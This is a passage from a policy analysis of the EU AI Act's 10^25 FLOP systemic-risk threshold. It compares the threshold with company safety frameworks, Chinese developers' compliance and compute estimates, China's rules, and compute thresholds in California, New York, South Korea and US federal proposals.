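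Under Google's framework, other governments can expect less information than the AI Office receives under the Code. Google "aims" to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The AI Office gets a report on every covered model, including those whose risks the company considers acceptable.

OpenAI's customer help page, *EU AI Act*, has a form for requesting documentation under the Act and for making complaints about the Code's copyright chapter. A company can easily limit a form like this to the EU without changing its models.

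OpenAI treats its Model Reports as the same documents that California's law calls "Transparency Reports". If a company prepares a single analysis for both authorities, work done for the EU may also improve what Californians learn about a model, though the company can still remove details from the public version.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can compare published frameworks, but they can seldom tell whether a company follows them. Security is particularly hard to check, since a company that revealed all its defences would help attackers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their promises to the US government. The average score for protecting model parameters was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the public had no evidence of good security, though the company's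 security may still have been good.

The public versions of OpenAI's and Google's frameworks do not commit the companies to the independent evaluation described in the Code, in Europe or elsewhere. Under the Code, signatories "will ensure" that independent experts evaluate their models, subject to exceptions. OpenAI's legal framework says only that the company "may" seek their input, and Google's wording is similarly cautious. Both companies might do more in practice, or explain to the AI Office why an exception applies.

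It is also hard to compare how companies implement the Code's commitment to allocate responsibility for risk. Google says that it has clearly assigned responsibilities across the organisation but does not name the people or bodies that can stop a release. The rules also still need interpretation. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* gave guidance on how companies should implement this commitment, including a detailed checklist. Until companies have had time to use such advice, differences between them may reflect uncertainty about the Code as well as resistance to it.

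A few additional disclosures would make the worldwide effect much easier to measure:

- **Regional differences.** Companies could state for each model whether customers in every region get the same version, filters and monitoring. At present, a user outside the EU would have to discover any difference by testing the service.
- **Reasons for changes.** The Code already requires companies to record how and why they update their frameworks. If they published the full explanations, outsiders could see which changes were due to the EU, California or the company's own experience.
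- **Dates and access for evaluators.** Companies could publish when outside testing began, how long it lasted and which version the evaluators received. This would show whether they give evaluators the recommended 20 business days for all major releases.
- **Models not offered in the EU.** If a company put such a model through the same tests and outside evaluation, it would be applying the measures where EU law did not require them.

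Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would be especially informative, because the EU presumption covers them but they fall below California's threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Any of them above 10^25 FLOP would provide a test case for at least one signatory. If Anthropic gives US customers the same safeguards and safety reports for these models as for its largest ones, California's requirements for models above 10^26 FLOP would not explain it. Anthropic's own policy still might, since the company was publishing its approach to severe risks long before either law applied.

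## Are Chinese developers bound by the line, and do they follow it?

EU law applies to Chinese developers as it does to American ones, once they offer a model in the EU. None of the major Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, has signed the Code of Practice, and there is no public evidence that any of them follows its safety measures anyway. But many of their best-known models probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The law requires much less for such models, especially if anyone can download them for free.

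### What is publicly known?

TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were on the first list of signatories. The European Commission's list of September 2026 still had none, and no later signature is publicly known. Chinese AI developers also did not sign the separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The only Chinese company named among that code's roughly 190 signatories was the computer maker Lenovo, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site.

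A company can comply without signing, so other signs matter too:

| Step | Known case among the five developers | Why this is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing an EU representative | None | Open-source models below the line do not need one, and companies do not have to announce it |
| Notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model | None | A developer may have no such model in the EU, or its notification may not be public |
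| Publishing a training summary on the EU template | None confirmed | Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Receiving a formal request for information | None | The Commission has not named the recipients |

Appointing a representative would be a fairly clear sign that a developer expects to deal with the AI Office. Under Article 54, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Office's requests.

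The training summary is the easiest step for outsiders to check, because it has to be public. The law firm Paul Weiss says it is due immediately for models that entered the EU market from 2 August 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so it has until 2027 to publish one. Zhipu released GLM-5 in 2026, so if it offers the model in the EU, it should already have published a summary.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026, partly because some companies had not published summaries of their training data. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen explained that the copyright questions went to these companies and to those that had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

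Some of these requests went to companies in Asia. A Chinese developer without a training summary would fit Virkkunen's description, but so would a Korean or Japanese one.

DeepSeek's dealings with European data protection authorities give some idea of how it might respond to the AI Act. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), the company accommodated Europe reluctantly and reactively, though it eventually took meaningful steps to fix problems. Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force after a year. The analysis attributes the company's uneven cooperation partly to market incentives and to how much power each regulator had over it. It also considers data protection law's requirement to appoint a representative an important enforcement tool. The AI Act has a similar requirement, but it exempts open-source models below the line.

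Chinese developers also show little sign of having adopted the Code's approach voluntarily. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frontier safety policies included none from China, although Zhipu had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such a policy.

### Which Chinese models are above 10^25 FLOP?

Epoch AI lists four Chinese models that probably exceed the line, developed by Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei. Huawei trained one of them, Pangu Ultra, on 13.2 trillion tokens. The model has 135 billion parameters, all of them active, so its training took about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. With the 30% error the Commission accepts, it could fall on either side of the line.

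The list ends in mid-2025, and the Chinese models that Huxiu describes as popular with Western companies are mostly different ones: DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM-5.2. Some Chinese developers publish enough about their models for a rough estimate with the usual formula:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
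| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu, 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

All three are mixtures of experts and, like DeepSeek-V3, stay below the line.

These estimates leave out reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, both of which can count under the EU rules. Kimi K2 would stay below the line even if these additions tripled its total, but GLM-5 would cross it if they added 50%. The newest models, such as DeepSeek V4, may also have used considerably more compute than their predecessors.

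Estimates are harder still for models that Chinese companies do not release for download. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, but did not publish how many of those parameters are active. With that much data, training would exceed 10^25 FLOP if the model had more than about 46 billion active parameters. A model of this size could well have that many, but outsiders can't confirm it.

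The EU threshold measures training compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. Huxiu instead equates 10^25 FLOP with about 70 billion parameters and concludes that Chinese models of that size or larger have systemic risk. But a dense model with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, both stayed below it.

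A model trained with little compute can still be capable. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) of the US Congress credited Chinese open-weight models with "near-frontier performance" and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for American alternatives, so it had an interest in this explanation. If the committee is right, the EU presumption will probably miss such models, because the compute used to train the American models doesn't count towards the Chinese ones. The Commission would have to designate the Chinese models itself.

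### What does the law waive for open-weight models?

A Chinese developer that publishes its model's parameters comes under the EU rules as soon as people in the EU can download them, even if it has no office or paying customers there. If the model qualifies as free and open-source, the developer is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It loses this exemption if the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, and the systemic-risk duties then apply as well.

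The Commission's guidelines deny the waiver to models described as "open" if their licences limit use to research or require large companies to ask for permission. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, required a separate agreement for products with more than 100 million monthly users. Its later Qwen3 open-weight models use the Apache licence, which has no such condition. Qwen3-Max does not qualify, because Alibaba sells access to it and keeps the parameters private.

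The waiver makes sense for ordinary models because companies can get much of the information they need by examining the published parameters and running their own tests. But publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

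Some of the systemic-risk duties fit open-weight models poorly. A developer has little reason to protect parameters against theft after publishing them, although security still matters before release. The developer also can't see what users do with copies on their own computers, so it has to rely on others to report incidents.

CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports that, even before the duties applied, European officials feared DeepSeek's success could encourage competitors to cut corners on safety to release similar small models as fast as possible. The duties for systemic-risk models would not prevent this if those models stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

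### Who is the provider when a European company downloads the model?

The original developer usually remains the provider of the model, and a company that builds a product on it becomes the provider of an AI system. The law firm Freshfields says this generally also applies when the developer supplies the model to a company outside the EU that then sells a product containing it in the EU.

However, a developer may not count as the provider if it clearly excludes distribution in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A company that puts the model on the EU market anyway becomes the provider instead. Without this exception, a developer that chose to stay out of the EU could become responsible there because of another company's decision.

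The Chinese technology group Tencent has used such an exclusion. Its licences for several Hunyuan models do not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent may have done this because of the AI Act, or because of data protection and other laws. A European company that ignores the exclusion breaches the licence and may also become the model's provider.

The exception can leave the duties with a company that cannot fulfil them, such as a small software firm that cannot summarise training data it has never seen. The rule should discourage careful companies from using excluded models, but it could also let a developer avoid the duties with one sentence in its licence while Europeans continue to download the files. No one has yet tested whether such a sentence is enough when the developer does nothing to block European downloads.

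### Example: a product built on DeepSeek-V3

If a company in Munich downloads DeepSeek-V3, runs it on its own servers and sells a customer service assistant based on it, DeepSeek remains the provider because it offers the model worldwide. DeepSeek must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, but it doesn't have to run safety evaluations under Article 55, because the model is below the 10^25 FLOP line.

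As the assistant's provider, the Munich company must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, and DeepSeek's open-source licence doesn't exempt it from this. If it sold the product for screening job applicants instead, the rules for high-risk systems would also apply from December 2027.

The company then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of old customer conversations, which takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A company that modifies DeepSeek-V3 becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times as much.

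Small changes to the example can shift the duties:

| Situation | Provider of the model | Consequence for the Munich company |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the model unchanged or fine-tunes it lightly | DeepSeek | Duties for its own product only |
| It rents access from a European cloud company that hosts the original model | Normally still DeepSeek | Duties for its own product only |
| It retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | The Munich company, for its version | Model duties for the modification as well |
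| It uses a different model whose developer clearly excluded the EU | The Munich company | All model duties, including those for systemic risk if the model is above 10^25 |
| It uses a different model above 10^25 that the developer offers in the EU | The developer | Duties for its own product, but the Commission could restrict the model |

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, similarly distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. One company can have several of these roles. The Munich firm integrates and fine-tunes the model, and it is a deployer as well if its own staff also use the assistant.

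The last row of the table shows a weakness in enforcement. If a Chinese developer ignored its duties for an open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but the Munich company's copy would still work. European customers would probably feel pressure before the developer did, because the customers have offices and assets in the EU and their own clients may ask whether the product is lawful.

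### Do China's own rules use a compute threshold?

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have been in force since August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

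TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, describes the assessment. The company samples its training data for illegal content and tests the service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The assessment covers risks ranging from political content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and intellectual property infringement. A national standard based on this document has applied since November 2025.

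None of these rules depends on training compute. A popular chatbot needs the assessment whether its model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train, and a much larger model may not need it if only researchers use it.

Chinese experts have considered a threshold, though. In September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached a certain level, which it did not specify. No known Chinese standard uses 10^25 FLOP. The recommendation alone is not evidence that China was following the EU, since the United States had already used a compute threshold in 2023.

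A Chinese developer that passes its domestic assessment has done only part of what the EU requires. It will have records of its training data and experience with testing, but a test for banned political content doesn't show whether a model can escape human control or help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### What could push Chinese developers to comply?

European demand is the main incentive for Chinese developers to follow the line. Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud business and is integrating Qwen models into its software for managing industrial products. It also reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. These are second-hand examples from a commentary, and they do not show how common such moves are.

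There is more evidence from the United States. AP (2026) reported in July that Chinese models were making inroads there, and AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) described pressure on American developers to lower their prices. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use was hard to track.

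Europe also has a political reason to want an alternative to American models. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for several weeks. Huxiu argues that this showed European companies how suddenly they could lose access to American technology. A downloaded Chinese model keeps working on a company's own computers whatever either government decides. But the economist Alicia García Herrero, quoted by Huxiu, warned that Europe could not rely on Chinese open-weight models either.

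Large European customers could demand compliance in their contracts. A company like Siemens needs to know what goes into its products, and its lawyers are likely to ask for documentation even where the law exempts the developer. Alibaba has more to lose than DeepSeek if it refuses, because it sells cloud services and runs the shopping platform AliExpress in Europe.

This only works if customers know which model they are using, because otherwise they can't ask its developer for anything. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reported that regulators were worried about companies using open-source software without realising that it relies heavily on Chinese AI.

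### What pulls the other way?

A developer that only publishes model weights may have many European users but almost no European revenue. It then loses little if the Commission restricts its model, and a fine is hard to collect if the developer has no assets in the EU. The market pressure behind the Brussels effect is therefore weak for such a company.

This may change as Chinese developers try to make money abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee described open-weight distribution as a deliberate strategy to increase global dependence on Chinese models and said the "monetization phase has begun". A developer that sells subscriptions or cloud access to Europeans could lose those customers if it doesn't comply. It may also lose the open-source exemption for the models it charges for.

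Chinese policy could limit such sales. A Huxiu commentary warned in August 2026 that if a developer signed the labelling code and promoted its open-weight models in Europe, Beijing might restrict their export. A developer that did not sign would face case-by-case checks in the EU and have no say in the rules. The commentary suggested that this dilemma might explain why no Chinese developer had signed, but no company has confirmed this. The argument concerns the labelling code, though a developer considering the Code of Practice would face a similar choice.

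Two months later, on 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

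The draft is milder towards open-source models than Huxiu feared, but it could still make it harder to comply with the EU rules. A Chinese company might need a licence to run a restricted model on servers in Frankfurt, where many European customers would prefer their data to be handled. Serving those customers from China would avoid the licence, but the EU duties would still apply.

It's also unclear whether a Chinese developer would need its government's permission to give the AI Office detailed technical documents or to let foreign evaluators test a restricted model without its safeguards. If so, the developer would need that government's approval to follow the Code's safety chapter.

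## Have other governments adopted the same number?

No government outside the EU is known to have made 10^25 FLOP the threshold for its AI safety duties. California, New York and South Korea all chose 10^26, the figure the United States had used in a 2023 executive order. A US rule on investment in China uses 10^25, but for a different purpose. The closest the EU figure has come to adoption elsewhere is in Anthropic's proposal for a US federal law.

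| Law | Training compute | Further condition | What crossing the threshold triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | More than 10^26 | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a public safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
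| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Duties close to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Additional risk criteria | Risk management over the system's whole life | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

### The United States chose its number first

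President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, along with how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that both figures were meant to be temporary. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

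The US can't have copied the EU threshold in its executive order. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold, and the European Parliament did not approve the text containing one until March 2024. If either influenced the other, the EU may have taken the idea of regulating by training compute from the US.

The US rule that does use 10^25 comes from the Treasury and took effect in January 2025. It bans certain American investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or 10^24 if the training data was mainly biological. Above 10^23, investors have to notify the Treasury of certain transactions. The rule does not require safety tests.

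Two of the Treasury's figures, 10^25 and 10^23, match EU ones. The Commission uses 10^23 as its rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, but it published that figure in July 2025, months after the Treasury's rule took effect. Regulators who choose powers of ten have few numbers to pick from, so a match alone is weak evidence of copying. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, neither the EU nor the American regulators explained why they chose their thresholds.

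### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

Every developer of such a model must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

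Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new frontier model. Every three months, by default, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

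California can impose a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion.

California also counts compute differently from the EU, so the same threshold would not always cover the same models in both places. California's total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but the law doesn't mention the generation of synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is not public. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the developer could argue that the Californian total is 9 × 10^25.

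There is little sign that California's legislators took their threshold from the EU. The law never mentions the AI Act or the Code. Its introductory findings credit the companies' existing safety frameworks and a policy working group that Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier frontier-model bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

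California's threshold could still change. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider thresholds in international standards, so the EU's threshold might influence its recommendation. But if Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. A federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore influence California more than the AI Act does.

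### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2025, while legislators were still working on SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom about the growing number of AI rules. The company asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

This would have given the Code legal effect in California, home to several leading developers, without a treaty. It would have spread the Code's duties but not the EU's threshold, because California would still have decided which models had to comply.

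The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea, limited to incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then choose to follow those instead. AGORA's text of the law has no equivalent for the EU Code or any other foreign framework.

A signatory can still reuse some of its work on the Code in California. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices, and allows them to put the required information in a larger document such as a system card. OpenAI can therefore prepare one risk assessment for both the EU and California, and appears to do so, judging by its legal framework. But California can penalise the company for breaking state law even if the AI Office is satisfied.

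### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first less similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. Unlike the EU's rules, it also covered models distilled from such a model. A bill in Arizona used the same criteria.

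Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the same threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

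New York's revenue test is also identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level: a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million, and a repeat violation $3 million. The two laws still differ in some ways; for example, New York gives its financial regulator broad powers to write more detailed rules.

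The wording of the amendments shows that New York copied California. California's legislature declared that it wanted more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same sentence, with "and" instead of "but". Text borrowed from the AI Act would instead have shown EU influence. Newsom had hoped other states would copy California's law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for them.

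Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### South Korea

South Korea is the best test of the EU's influence because its officials compared their threshold with the EU's in writing. The country's AI Basic Act and the enforcement decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

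When the South Korean government published the draft decree in November 2025, it said it had set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP after considering overseas trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A footnote in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26, so officials knew the EU figure when they chose the American one.

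The ministry did look to the EU on other points. It noted, for example, that the AI Act also exempts national security uses. Large foreign companies may need a domestic agent in Korea, much as the EU requires an authorised representative, but the ministry did not say where this idea came from.

A higher threshold also suited the ministry's aim of promoting the AI industry and keeping regulation to the necessary minimum. Min writes in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that many observers had expected a framework closer to the EU's.

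Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of systems above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combines the compute threshold with additional risk criteria.

According to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, a January 2026 repost of a news story, the Korean government believed that no existing model met the bar. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the Korean threshold. The government may have relied on the extra criteria, or it may have had different estimates. Either way, Korea's rule could apply to fewer models than one would expect from its threshold. The ministry also promised not to impose fines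 for at least the first year.

Korea's choice fits Crum's "experimentalist" account, in which governments study each other's laws and select from them, better than the idea that the EU sets the rule for other countries. It also shows that the American figure remained attractive after Trump revoked the order that introduced it.

### Example: a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose an American company with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it worldwide. That amount of compute is five times the EU threshold but half the American and Korean thresholds.

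| Rule | What it requires for this model |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model |
| 2023 US executive order | Nothing, even if it were still in force |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing, if the company has never trained a model above 10^26 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No frontier-model duties when the law takes effect |
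| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No duties for high-performance AI, although labelling rules and rules for sensitive uses may apply |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | Testing, public risk reports, independent evaluation and security, if the company meets the AI revenue or research spending condition |

If the company also has a model above 10^26 FLOP, California treats it as a frontier developer. The state then encourages but does not require it to report serious incidents involving the smaller model, and whistleblower rules protect its risk staff when they report catastrophic dangers from any of its general models. The rest of the law still applies only to the larger model.

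The smaller model can also exceed 10^26 FLOP later. If the company adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and the company has to publish a transparency report when it releases the new version in California. In Korea, the model would reach the compute threshold but would still have to meet the other criteria.

Several leading models are probably in a similar situation, since Kaplan has said that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP. None of the other laws places equivalent duties on such models, so American and Korean users depend on each developer's own policies or on safety work it does for the EU.

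### Anthropic's proposal for a 10^25 threshold

In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called its 10^26 FLOP threshold "an acceptable starting point", while warning that it could miss some powerful models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government, proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP (Anthropic, 2026).

A developer would be covered if it met two conditions:

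- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, let an independent evaluator review their assessments, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the proposal, argued that AI was advancing too fast for transparency rules alone to be enough.

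Anthropic says it based the scope on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". The framework does not mention the EU, the AI Act or the Code. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might be better. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

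The rest of the framework resembles California's rules more than the EU's. Anthropic recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the 15-day deadline is also California's. The framework's list of risks covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, but omits harmful manipulation, which the EU Code requires signatories to examine.

Anthropic's choice of the number may be connected to the EU. It signed the Code and already has to meet the EU duties for its models above 10^25 FLOP, so the same threshold at home would burden it less than a competitor that stays out of Europe. This is consistent with Bradford's prediction that exporters will lobby their own governments to adopt a foreign standard they already meet. But it would also be consistent if Anthropic had chosen the number for safety reasons, so the company's own explanation is better evidence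 of its motive than the fit with Bradford's prediction.

### The leaked bill and David Sacks's objection

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and could cause harm on the scale in California's definition. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model. Independent evaluators would register with the department, but developers could pay them.

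A day later, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft's compute threshold in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

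Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. The article put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is right that a well-funded start-up can now afford 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Using Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation, this takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, it costs around $17 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

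However, Anthropic's June framework would not cover a start-up that trained such a model until the company earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. If the bill keeps these conditions, it would exempt most start-ups, though more companies could meet them as the industry grows. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no such condition, so Sacks's objection applies more strongly to the AI Act than to Anthropic's framework.

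The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is also doubtful. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview used about half that much compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks might exclude some of the most capable models.

In October, according to Stanciuc, Anthropic replied to a different complaint, about the draft's pre-emption clause, which would replace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told legislators that the clause's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc. AI safety advocates had disliked the clause and had also criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state laws only with a federal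 regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

If Congress passed the bill with both the threshold and the pre-emption clause, the lower federal figure could replace 10^26 for much of what California and New York regulate. The EU's number would then apply in the largest AI-producing country, although legislators would have taken it from an American company.

### The federal approach in 2026

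The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an agreement that *Trump setzt bei KI-Unternehmen auf unverbindliche Selbstregulation* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) calls the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and xAI founder Elon Musk. Mark Zuckerberg also signed, although Meta has refused to sign the EU Code.

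The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check them and create a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They should also make sure that their AI does not hack other systems "in unintended ways". The text is under 400 words (AFP, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

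None of the reported commitments in Trump's AI accord depends on training compute. Some resemble the Code's provisions on internal responsibility for risks and independent evaluation, but the accord leaves the details to the companies. Trump called it "morally binding", while Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted its lack of legal force with EU fines of up to 3% of turnover. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", so a later statute could need a threshold.

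Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month's export controls on Anthropic showed that the government could stop a release by other means. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so the public couldn't tell whether training compute was a factor in it.

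### Did countries with EU-style AI laws copy the threshold?

Several countries in Latin America and elsewhere have borrowed from the AI Act, but there is no known case in which they also took over the 10^25 threshold. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from a Washington think tank that opposes such borrowing, gives these examples:

- **Brazil.** The Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 that follows the EU's risk categories and imposes similar duties. When ITIF wrote, the bill still needed the approval of the lower house and the president.
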